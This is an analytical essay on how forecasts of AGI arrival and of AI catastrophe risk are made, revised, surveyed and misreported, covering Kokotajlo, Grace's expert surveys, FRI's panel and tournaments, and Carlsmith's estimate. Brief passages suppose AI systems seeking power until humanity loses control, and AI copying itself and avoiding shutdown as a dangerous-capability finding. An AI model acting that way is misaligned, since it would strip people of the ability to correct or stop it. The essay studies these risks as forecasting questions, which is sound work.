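If a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, Kokotajlo's original date will have been better than the ones he replaced it with. That single success would not show that his reasons in 2022 were sound. The new forecast may also be impossible to score, because it assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown and the forecasters behind it are calling for one. If developers slow down and 2027 ends without such a system, nobody will be able to tell whether the date was wrong.

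### How the press reported the revisions

Journalists tended to describe each revision as a change of heart. In January 2026, when Kokotajlo's dates were moving later, eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) said that a "Leading AI Doomsayer" had rethought the timeline for humanity's end. Several newspapers also attributed the wrong date to him. The project's website showed results from Lifland's inputs by default, and reporters took them for Kokotajlo's, even though the page labeled them as Lifland's. The project has since changed the default.

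In November the dates moved the other way, and 凤凰网 ran a headline that Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher, had changed his position. In its summary line, the page misreported that the forecast for a superhuman AI researcher had moved forward by five months. The article correctly reported that AI's contribution to the pace of research was about five months ahead of the scenario. Kokotajlo's own median had moved by much more. Nine days after the forecast, the military news site Defense One published *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) under a headline that kept the uncertainty, attributing to experts the view that superintelligent AI "may arrive as soon as next year".

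Coverage like this gives forecasters a reason not to revise, because someone who repeats the same date for twenty years is never reported to have backed down.

### Other forecasters, and two who did not move

FutureSearch's tracker covers 15 people and groups, including Dario Amodei, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the forecasting website Metaculus. In 2023 and 2024, most of them moved to earlier dates. In 2025, only Benjamin Todd moved earlier, while Amodei, Metaculus and others moved later. Everyone who updated between January and April 2026 moved earlier.

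Such turning points suggest that the forecasters were responding to the same events, or to one another. Slow absorption of old news would not easily explain them, because people who absorb news at different speeds should change direction at different times. FutureSearch links the three periods to the successes of OpenAI, then of Google, Meta and xAI, and then of Anthropic.

The tracker's author also admits to feeling able to predict the direction of the next update, and treats that as a reason to update at once, as the martingale rule requires. The AI Futures Project's next two forecasts both moved to earlier dates.

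The comparison is rough. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026), a fuller version of the same post, explains that its author rounded the forecasts to four dates, guessed some of the ranges and judged definitions generously, so that a "superhuman coder" could count as AGI. It included only forecasters who had published at least two dated forecasts with some measure of uncertainty. That favours people who revise, so the tracker can't show how many others have kept their earlier forecasts.

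Two of the best-known dates have hardly moved. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, has put AGI at about 2028 since at least 2011. The inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted in 1999 that computers would reach human-level intelligence by 2029, and repeated the date in 2024. Both dates now look plausible given the November forecast.

A forecaster who keeps the same date may still have updated a good deal. In 2011, Legg's date for AGI, 2028, was 17 years away. If he had thought that AGI had the same chance of arriving every year, and had since learned only that it had not arrived, he would now still put it 17 years away, in 2043. To keep saying 2028, he would have needed evidence that moved his estimate 15 years earlier, which the progress of the past decade may well have provided. But he would also say 2028 if he had paid no attention to AI since 2011, so only the reasons he gave along the way could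 show whether he had updated.

An unrevised forecast can also turn out right by luck. If a hundred people each picked a different year of this century and never changed it, about five would be within two years of the right answer, whenever AGI arrived. People would remember those five and forget the rest. Kurzweil based his date on the steady fall in the cost of computing, so it deserves more credit than a guess, but it still can't show that refusing to revise is a good method.

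### The claim that AGI is always 15 to 25 years away

An older explanation for long-lasting estimates is that people keep predicting AI the same number of years away, so the predicted date moves later. In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed fewer than a hundred dated predictions of human-level AI, made over about sixty years, and reported that the predicted dates clustered 15 to 25 years after the predictions were made. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* counts only 41 statements since 2000 in a version of the same collection, which MIRI had sponsored. If a third of those 41 fell in the 15-to-25-year range, the true share could be anywhere from about a fifth to almost a half.

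If forecasters do keep placing AGI 15 to 25 years away, they need not be biased. Anyone who thinks AGI has a constant yearly chance of arriving, between 2.7% and 4.5%, will always give a median 15 to 25 years ahead. But the two best-documented forecasters changed their estimates much more than this. The time Kokotajlo expected until AGI fell from 52 years to two and a half before rising again, and Lifland's fell from 39 years to six.

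The collection also has a selection problem, because people who expect AGI soon are more likely to enter the field and make public predictions. Suppose half of a large population expects AGI in 2040 and half in 2080, on equally good evidence. If 8% of the first group and 2% of the second enter the field, four out of five people in it will expect 2040.

As expected, AI Impacts found that the typical AGI researcher in its collection gave a date about two decades earlier than other AI researchers, whose dates were several decades earlier than those of people outside the field. But the groups are small, with 13 statements from AGI researchers since 2000, 16 from other AI researchers, and six each from futurists and everyone else. Of the surveys AI Impacts had recorded, 80% were of AI or AGI researchers. It concluded that published predictions were probably decades too early, but accepted that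 researchers' greater expertise could also explain the gap between groups.

Lifland reached his 2021 median of 2060 partly by correcting for this selection effect. By April 2025 he had moved it to 2031, 29 years earlier. The effect may well have been real, but the people he discounted were closer to his later estimates than he was in 2021, which shows the risk of making the correction.

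## What repeated surveys of experts show about arrival dates

Kokotajlo and Lifland are only two forecasters, and they influence each other. A survey collects dates from hundreds or thousands of people, and researchers can repeat the same questions to measure how far the group's forecasts have moved. Two projects do this for AI. One has surveyed large numbers of AI researchers four times since 2016, and the other surveys the same panel of experts and superforecasters every month.

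### Four waves of one questionnaire

Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, ran the Expert Survey on Progress in AI in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Her team writes to every author it can reach who has recently published in certain leading AI conferences and journals. The first two surveys covered two conferences. In 2023 the team covered six venues and wrote to about 20,000 researchers, of whom 15% replied, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. It paid participants and described the topic in the invitation only as "the future of AI progress", so that researchers worried about extinction would be no more inclined to answer than others.

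The main question is when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents judge when this will become possible, whether or not anyone uses the machines, and assume that nothing seriously disrupts science in the meantime. In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), half of the respondents say how many years it will take for the chance that such machines are possible to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half give the chance within 10, 20 and 40 years.

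Either way, each person supplies three points. The team fits a smooth curve to each person's points, averages the curves, and reports the year in which the average reaches 50%. That year can differ from the typical respondent's own date. If three people put the chance of arrival by 2047 at 90%, 45% and 15%, the average is 50% and the group's date is 2047, although two of the three think it will probably take longer.

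In a second question, respondents estimate when machines will be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people, known in the survey as full automation of labour. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) compares the first three waves.

| Wave | Respondents | 50% chance that machines beat people at every task | 50% chance that machines can do every occupation |
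|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | After 2120 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The forecast date for AI doing every task moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, a period that included GPT-3. *2022 AI expert survey results* (2022), the team's first summary, describes the same result as a timeline about eight years shorter, because respondents expected to wait 37 years instead of 45. (The team first calculated 2059 and later corrected it to 2060.) Both descriptions are accurate. As with Shane Legg's 2028 forecast, a group that gives nearly the same date six years later may have taken in a good deal of evidence or given the question very little thought.

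*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the first wave, reports median answers for full automation of labour of 50 years for a 10% chance, 100 years for a 50% chance and 200 years for a 90% chance. These look more like convenient round numbers than calculated results.

Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, and the forecast date for automating every task moved 13 years earlier. The date for automating every occupation moved 48 years earlier. Dates for 32 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry and writing a hit song, moved only one year earlier on average, and eleven of them moved later. If researchers had learned enough in a year to bring forward the automation of every task by 13 years, they should probably have changed their forecasts for individual tasks more. It seems likelier that many of them had only a vague sense of the distant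 date and that a year of excitement changed it.

Nordhaus's test can't help here because three published dates give only two revisions, and each wave includes mostly different people, so the date may change because of who answered. Grace and colleagues checked whether the four extra venues affected the opinions reported in 2023 and found no notable effect.

AI Impacts ran the fourth wave in December 2024 and released the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. The title suggests that expected arrival dates had moved earlier again. But the answers were 21 months old by then, so they show what AI researchers thought before *AI 2027* came out, which may not be their current view.

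### What the wording does to the date

In 2023, Grace and colleagues randomly assigned respondents to one of two question formats. One group estimated how many years it would take to reach a given probability of machines beating people at every task. The other estimated the probability that this would happen within a given number of years. The first group put a 50% chance 17 years away, and the second put it 34 years away. Because the formats were assigned at random, the difference comes from how the question was asked. Grace and colleagues do not know which format is more accurate, so they give them equal weight. If they had used only one, the headline date for 2023 would have been 2040 or 2057.

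The gap between tasks and occupations is larger still, at about 70 years, and has been above 60 in every wave that Grace and colleagues compare. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every occupation. The researchers called the result surprising and offered several possible reasons:

- Only the question about tasks tells people to assume that science continues without major disruption.
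- People who get the question about occupations first give dates for truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then name a job they think will be among the last to go. Thinking of hard cases may push the final answer later.
- Some respondents may picture physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task", or may answer about when employers will replace people, despite the instructions.

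Changing the question therefore moves the date about five times as far as it moved in the year ChatGPT appeared. AI Impacts keeps the questions almost identical so that any bias from the wording should be about the same each time. This makes changes between waves more trustworthy than the dates themselves. But a stable date can also come partly from a stable questionnaire. If most respondents have no real opinion about the 2060s and take their cue from the question, the same question will get much the same answer each time, and the agreement between waves will look like a settled view.

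The fixed-years format always offers people 10, 20 and 40 years from now, which could make their predicted dates get later with each survey. Someone who spreads her answers across those options without thinking about the calendar will give the same number of years in every wave, so her predicted date will move a year later each year. The combined date did not move later between 2016 and 2022, so respondents were not just doing this.

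A single year also hides analysts' choices, such as which curve to fit and how to average. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* reanalysed the 2023 data with tasks and occupations combined. It recommends leaving the median out of short summaries and saying instead that experts think full automation is unlikely (20%) to be feasible by 2048 but probable (80%) by 2103. This range is less quotable than 2047 but also less likely to be mistaken for a prediction.

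Selection bias is a smaller worry here than in the collections of public predictions. Sarma and colleagues warn that surveys of this kind may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about AI, but the survey's check on who failed to reply suggests, if anything, the opposite bias. Researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were less likely than others to reply, and those who did expected machines to beat people at every task about 11 years earlier than other respondents did.

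### The same people, nine months apart

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel in 2025. Its members include computer scientists, economists, people from industry and policy, and superforecasters. FRI surveys them monthly, mostly about things that can be checked within a few years, and puts the same questions to a sample of the public. Because the same panel members come back, a change in their average can't be due to a change in who answered.

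The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares forecasts from summer 2025 with those from April and May 2026. In all, 264 experts and superforecasters answered both times. The first repeated question was about AI's effect on society by 2040. Panelists spread their probability over a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, on which credit cards are a level 7 ("technology of the decade"), electricity is an 8 ("of the century"), agriculture is a 9 and the rise of humans is a 10.

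| Group | Average level, mid-2025 | Average level, spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

FRI also reports that 74% of "participants" stayed within one point of their first forecast. This figure appears just after the 264 and the public's average, and FRI does not say whether it includes the public.

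The 74% figure makes the panel look more settled than it was. One point on this scale is the difference between electricity and agriculture, so a person could change her mind about AI a great deal and still be counted as unchanged. The share of experts whose single most likely level was "technology of the century" rose from 38% to 53% in nine months. The superforecasters' most common choice moved from "technology of the decade" in 2025 to "technology of the century" in 2026.

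The other 26% moved by more than a whole level, 15% of participants upwards and 11% downwards. That is a lot of movement in nine months, and much of it was probably noise, since it went both ways. The average moved much less than the individuals did, as with the growth forecasts that Dovern and colleagues studied. Few of these people seem attached to their old number, and many may not have remembered it.

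### AGI by majority vote

In the spring 2026 wave, FRI also asked about AGI. It defined this as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Nobody has a test for that, so FRI asked for the probability that more than half of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and in which year this would happen if it did.

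The median expert gave an 80% chance of agreement before 2100. If it came, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median year of 2047.

These medians leave out the 20% chance that the panel never agrees this century. Most published timelines include the chance of a long delay, so the two are not comparable until that 20% is put back. An expert with the median answers gives agreement by 2050 a probability of

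0.8 × 0.5 = 40%.

She reaches 50% overall when the conditional probability is 0.5 / 0.8 = 62.5%, which is halfway between her 50% at 2050 and her 75% at 2065. Her ordinary median date is therefore about 2057. (This treats the median answers to separate questions as if one person had given them all, so it's only approximate.)

A vote lets FRI reward accurate forecasts about a question that has no official answer, but it also changes what people are forecasting. If AGI arrives in 2040 and sceptics on the panel take five years to accept that it has, the correct forecast is 2045. A panelist who expects her colleagues to keep raising their standard for AGI should give a later date than when she thinks AGI will arrive.

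Critics have already found one case where this kind of question misled readers. In the panel's first wave, FRI described slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030 and asked what percentage of panelists would choose each scenario as the best match at that point. Experts' average answer for the rapid scenario was 23%, which FRI first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. But someone who is certain that 23% of the panel will vote for "rapid" should answer 23%, even though she gives "rapid" no chance of winning. The blogger titotal explained the error in detail. *Introducing LEAP*, FRI's announcement of the panel, now says that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose that scenario.

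Another objection concerned the scenarios, which appear in the panel's first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). In the "slow" scenario, by 2030 AI can do about half of freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, matches a competent assistant on well-defined tasks of up to an hour, and can make a three-minute song as good as a record label's. Panelists had no option for less progress than this. Critics thought that calling it "slow" gave panelists an idea of what normal progress would be. One of the researchers replied that panelists were choosing the *best* match, so anyone who expected less could still choose "slow", but accepted that reports of the results should say so.

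The complaint that the scenario was too ambitious now looks weaker than the complaint about the label. By May 2026, a model had an 80% success rate on programming tasks that take a skilled person three hours. But a label can anchor people's expectations whether or not it proves accurate.

### Forecasts checked against results

In a different survey, which Epoch AI helped to score, 421 people forecast what would happen by the end of 2025. They were recruited mainly through social media and a newsletter. Half of them expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, so they were much more bullish than Grace's respondents.

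| What they forecast for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning research problems (human expert = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Fixing real software bugs | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybersecurity competition tasks | 62% | 82% |
| Simple tasks on a computer desktop | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
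| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasters predicted benchmark results well and revenue badly. Part of the revenue error looks like anchoring. The questionnaire gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion, but the OpenAI portion dated from August 2024, and the true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the starting figure. The same growth from the correct figure would have given about $22 billion, so the outdated starting figure accounts for roughly 40% of the error. The rest came from underestimating growth, which was nearly fivefold.

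Members of FRI's panel were further off. Todd, who joined it in August 2025 and was more bullish than most, forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He forecast a score of 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, by the end of 2026. That was well above the panel's average, but AI reached 53% a year before then. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and it had passed $100 billion by July. The panel was more accurate about the wider economy, where it expected little effect on growth or jobs by now.

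AI nearly reached the forecast time horizon before the survey closed. FRI asked for the longest programming task that AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026. When the survey opened on 20 April, the record was 1.5 hours. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

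The largest miss was in mathematics. In 2023, Grace's respondents expected AI to solve a long-standing open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in 27 years, or by 2050. According to Todd, the median in the December 2024 survey was about 2054, four years later despite another year of progress, although only a fraction of respondents see each such question and the shift may be noise. OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, the same month AI Impacts released the 2054 forecast. Todd had put the chance of such a solution by the end of 2027 at 7%.

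Some forecasts have expected AI to progress faster than it did. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a small website that tracks prominent predictions, found that only one of the five due by September 2026 had come true. The other four had all predicted too much too soon, including Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. But the site picks "the loudest public predictions", which tend to be extreme. Todd thinks that when AI companies' leaders promised something within six months, someone who expected it within six to 18 months would have done well. The surveys include few people who make such loud predictions, and since 2025 they have mostly erred by expecting progress to be too slow.

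### Why the dates move slowly

Todd attributes his early misses to caution. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether it would stay on the faster trend or return to the old one, so he often forecast something halfway between. That was reasonable at the time. But a forecaster who gives each trend an even chance, then sees a year of results that are three times as likely under the faster one, should raise that trend's probability to 75% and stop forecasting the midpoint. Todd says that by the end of 2025 he had corrected for this, and his later forecasts were more accurate. He predicted a time horizon of about six hours at the end of 2026, which looked on track in October.

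The panel as a whole had not made the same correction by the following spring. It forecast a rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, which is log₂(3.4/1.5) ≈ 1.2 doublings in a little over eight months, or about seven months per doubling. Kokotajlo was using four months at the time. The panel's longer-range forecasts were slower still. Going from 3.4 hours to 8 takes another 1.2 doublings, so at seven months each, AI would reach 8 hours around September 2027. The median expert said 2030, which fits the 2026 forecast only if progress slows to less than a quarter of its pace as soon as 2026 ends. Superforecasters said 2028, which requires a much smaller slowdown.

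This is the clearest sign of under-reaction in the surveys. The forecast for the next few months reflected too little of the recent trend, and the forecast for later years reflected even less, though some experts may have had good reasons to expect a slowdown, such as limits on money or chips, and the two medians may come from different people.

Forecasters' under-reaction on benchmarks still doesn't show that 2050 is too late for AGI, because people can agree about benchmarks and disagree about what they mean. In the survey that Epoch AI scored, respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, whose timelines are decades apart largely because Erdil thinks benchmark scores say less about how close AGI is. FRI's definition favours Erdil's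 view because it requires AI to outperform skilled people in *every* non-physical occupation. The date therefore depends on the slowest occupation, and rapid progress in mathematics and programming may not bring it closer. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* contrasts AI's breakthrough in mathematics with its continuing struggles to run a business.

But a stricter reading of AGI can't fully explain FRI's later date, because FRI's definition is in most respects less demanding than Grace's. It leaves out physical work, tolerates failure on a tenth of tasks and lets the AI cost five times as much as a person. Grace's respondents gave 2047 in 2023. FRI's experts, asked two and a half years and several generations of models later, gave 2050, or about 2057 once the chance of no agreement is included. Different people answered, and the need for a majority vote adds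 some delay. Still, the date for an easier target should not have moved later after a run of results that beat most forecasts. Either many of the panel's experts had not worked through what the recent results implied for AGI, or the answers depend so much on how researchers ask the question that neither date deserves much weight.

The panel's AGI date has no earlier figure to compare it with, so it can't yet show whether panelists are holding on to old estimates. The panel answered six months before METR's report persuaded Lifland and colleagues that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. If FRI repeats the question, it will learn how the same people respond to that evidence. FRI could also apply Coibion and Gorodnichenko's method to the panel's benchmark forecasts, which can be checked within a year or two, to estimate how much weight panelists give their old figures.

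## Why catastrophe probabilities are hard to dislodge

Nobody can score a probability of AI catastrophe the way FRI can score its panel's benchmark forecasts. Suppose one forecaster gives a 10% chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100, and another gives 0.38%. If extinction happens, nobody will be left to score the forecasts. If humanity survives, the first forecaster will have given that outcome a 90% chance and the second 99.62%, so survival would favour the second by only 1.1 to 1. A reader who had trusted them equally should then favour the second by about 53% to 47%.

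A high risk estimate can also lower the risk, because it leads people to work harder on prevention (Rowe and Beard 2018, *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments*). If governments act on a forecast of a 10% chance of catastrophe and nothing goes wrong, the forecast may have been too high, or it may have been right and helped prevent a disaster.

Catastrophe is also less clearly defined than the arrival of AGI. In Undark's podcast episode *Will Artificial Intelligence Kill Us All?* (2024), Kokotajlo put the chance that AI kills everyone at "like, I don't know, 20 percent" and the chance of some sort of catastrophe at about 70%. Someone quoting his p(doom) could use either figure.

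### The researchers' 5%

The most quoted group estimate comes from Katja Grace's surveys of AI researchers. Respondents divided their probability among five possible long-run effects of human-level machines on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median probability for the worst outcome was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023.

That median stayed the same while the answers changed. Grace's *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) reported that 48% of respondents gave the worst outcome at least a 10% chance. In 2023 the share was 38%, a figure quoted in the treaty proposal *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The average also fell, from 14% in AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* to 9% a year later. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so the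 median either jumps from one round number to the next or does not move. In 2022, if another 2 or 3% of respondents had said 10%, the median would have doubled.

Grace does not claim much precision for the figure. In her later defence of the survey for AI Impacts, she says that readers should treat the answers as rough estimates and that the right response is often to study the question more carefully. She also says it is unclear what respondents had in mind, since some wrote about harms other than extinction.

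Respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same 5% median. Grace takes this as evidence that worried researchers did not inflate the result. It also suggests that many people reach 5% without much thought, perhaps to mean "small, but not negligible". Grace argues that someone who meant one in a million would have entered 0% or 1%. That is a good reason to think 5% does not mean almost zero, but it doesn't show that 5% differs meaningfully from 2% or 10%.

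### How 162 answers became half of AI researchers

In 2022 Grace added two questions about the probability of AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and showed each to a random selection of respondents. The median was 5% among the 149 people who answered about AI advances in general, and 10% among the 162 who answered about humans failing to control advanced AI. The second figure should not be higher, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause such a disaster. Grace called the result weird and thought it might be chance, because different people answered each question and both medians lay near the divide between answers of 5% and 10%.

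Chance now looks like a weaker explanation for the gap between versions of the question. In 2023, AI Impacts collected between 655 and 1,321 answers to each version. The medians were again 5% and 10%, and the averages were 16.2% and 19.4%. Naming a cause probably makes the disaster easier to imagine. The same survey's average for an "extremely bad" outcome was only 9%, although that category ought to include extinction and permanent disempowerment.

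The 10% became famous through a New York Times essay by Harari, Harris and Raskin (2023), *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill*. They asked readers to imagine boarding an aeroplane when half the engineers who built it say it has a 10% chance of crashing. Stuff's *Hold your AI horses experts warn* (2023) quotes the essay as saying that "half of those surveyed", out of 700 researchers, gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or disempowerment "from future AI systems". The 10% figure actually came from 162 people. The essay also left out the condition that humans fail to control AI, so its wording was close to the general question, whose median was 5%.

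Later versions of the claim dropped more of its details. The fact-check *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk* (2023) quotes two of them. Harris's website said that half of "AI researchers" gave at least a 10% chance of extinction through loss of control, but didn't mention disempowerment. Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns on AI risk, left out both disempowerment and loss of control in his Time article.

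The fact-check's objection that only 4% of the 4,271 people invited answered the question is weak. The survey's response rate was 17%, and Grace's team chose at random who saw each question. The 162 people who answered it therefore represent the other respondents reasonably well, with a margin of error of about eight percentage points.

The campaigners could have made nearly the same point accurately by saying that 48% of the 2022 respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome. In 2023, that share ranged from 38% to 51% depending on the question, so "half" was accurate only for the wording that produced the highest share.

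### Ord's 1 in 10 and Carlsmith's 5%

Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at 1 in 6, and the chance of one caused by AI at 1 in 10. Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which people could survive, for example under a permanent tyranny. He warned that each of his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low, so his estimate for AI spans about 3% to 30%.

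*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), which models how AI risk affects economic growth, gives Ord's figure as the probability of human extinction by 2100, with about 10 percentage points from AI. Ord estimated the risk of existential catastrophe, which includes outcomes other than extinction, over a period ending about 20 years later, and said his figures could be off by a factor of three. The paper calls experts' figures "guesstimates", but a reader who takes only the 10% from it would be citing something Ord did not estimate.

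Joe Carlsmith's 5% estimate has a clearer structure because he multiplied six probabilities, each assuming the earlier steps have happened. He called them rough and subjective. The last column below shows the effect of raising five of them slightly.

| Step, by 2070 | Carlsmith, 2021 | Slightly higher |
|---|---|---|
| Developers can build the relevant kind of advanced AI at a reasonable cost | 65% | 75% |
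| They have strong incentives to build and use it | 80% | 92% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe but attractive ones | 40% | 46% |
| Some systems seek power in ways that do great damage | 65% | 75% |
| This grows until humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 46% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% |
| All six | 5% | 10% |

No step has changed by more than 12 percentage points, yet the overall probability has doubled. The result depends heavily on judgements that few people could defend to within ten points. The number of steps also matters, since anyone who gives each of six steps a probability of about 61% will also arrive at 5%.

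Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10% in May 2022, thirteen months after he published the report. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament began the next month. Its background material on AI listed seven earlier estimates, reportedly including Ord's and Carlsmith's. Four of the seven were exactly 5% and none was above 10%, so participants probably saw Carlsmith's old figure.

### Ranges from interviews

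On a podcast in 2023, Dario Amodei gave his best-known range, a 10–25% chance that "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale ...". In 2025 he told Axios there was a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly", according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Rowe and Beard had warned that policymakers and journalists tend to replace a range with its middle or one of its ends. Amodei himself gave the top of his earlier range, so he may have become more worried or merely simplified. Axios quotes his figure beside extinction estimates, although neither of his phrases means extinction.

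In a BBC radio interview in December 2024, Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, put the chance that AI leads to human extinction within three decades at 10–20%, according to *Does AI pose an existential risk?* (Snoswell, Shafiabady and colleagues, 2025). Axios repeats the range without the deadline, and *The Economics of p(doom)* puts Hinton at about 50%. Both figures could be sincere if one were his own judgement and the other allowed for colleagues who disagree, but readers who see only one figure cannot tell which kind it is.

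In September 2026, estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe reached a much larger public. A resignation post by an Anthropic researcher drew more than 110 million views, and Evan Hubinger, who leads one of the company's safety teams, backed it by putting the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. Axios explained that inside a lab, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. If so, a researcher might keep saying 10% despite a good deal of new evidence, because the uncertainty would still be enormous.

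### Months of argument

FRI designed its persuasion tournament to test whether people with opposing views could change each other's minds. From June to October 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts worked on 59 questions. They first made forecasts alone, then discussed them within their own group, and later debated the other group. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023). FRI rewarded good arguments and paid bonuses for correctly predicting what other participants would say.

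| Median probability by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of people die within five years, from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Human extinction, from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% (AI specialists) |

Extinction here meant that fewer than 5,000 people were left. Besides the gap between the two groups, the AI specialists disagreed among themselves. A quarter of them gave a probability of 0.25% or less and another quarter gave 12% or more, at least a 48-fold difference.

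Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that few minds changed during its forecasting tournament, "even among the most active participants". Karger and colleagues found that the participants most worried about AI overestimated how worried the others were. The tournament was not an ideal test of whether argument changes minds, because about half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and some participants complained that 59 questions left little time for the few that mattered.

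The Forecasting Research Institute then ran a more intensive version in April and May 2023. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes eight weeks of reading, writing and video calls between 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The concerned group's median for existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed this to GPT-4 having made policymakers and the public pay attention. Each side could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding does not explain the gap.

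Much of the disagreement was about timing. Both groups gave powerful AI about a 90% chance of arriving by 2100. The sceptics gave a median of 30% and the concerned group 40% when asked about the next thousand years and a wider set of disasters that included very low human well-being. But the concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping events by 2045, and the sceptics not until 2450. A question about risk before 2100 therefore covers most of the risk the concerned group expects, but little of what the sceptics expect.

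### Why news about AI moves the figure so little

FRI asked the 22 participants which events by 2030 would do most to change their minds. One of the strongest candidates was METR or a similar group finding that an AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Learning whether this had happened was expected to narrow a typical gap of 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) measured how much the answers to various forecasting questions would tell eight skilled forecasters about whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100, as a share of what they would learn from being told the outcome. The most informative question, at 6.3%, was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and the response would be ineffectual. None of the most popular questions about AI scored above 0.3%, and the one asking when machines would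 match human intelligence scored 0.14%.

Even a clear result can therefore have a small effect. The first 38 of the tournament's questions now have answers, and Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given the actual outcomes on four AI benchmarks an average probability of 9.7%, and experts had given them 24.6%. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a 2.3% probability.

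If we treat each average as the probability of a single result, a reader who had trusted the two groups equally should now give the experts' view of AI about 72% of the weight and the other group's 28%. Those weights raise the combined estimate of AI extinction risk from 1.7% to 2.3%. Even that increase may be too large, because FRI found no correlation between accuracy on these short-run questions and views on long-run risk.

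### Two surveys from 2026

In February 2026, 59 people attending a summit for leaders in AI safety and related fields estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause before 2100. The median was 25%, the average was 34%, and the answers ranged from 5% to 95%. The organisers had invited people who work on these risks, so the results are weak evidence of what experts in general think. One respondent put the probability of extinction alone below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment.

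Respondents who expected AGI sooner tended to give a higher p(doom), but the correlation was only −0.25. Differences in AGI dates therefore account for about 6% of the variation in p(doom), and a person can move her date by ten years with little change in her p(doom).

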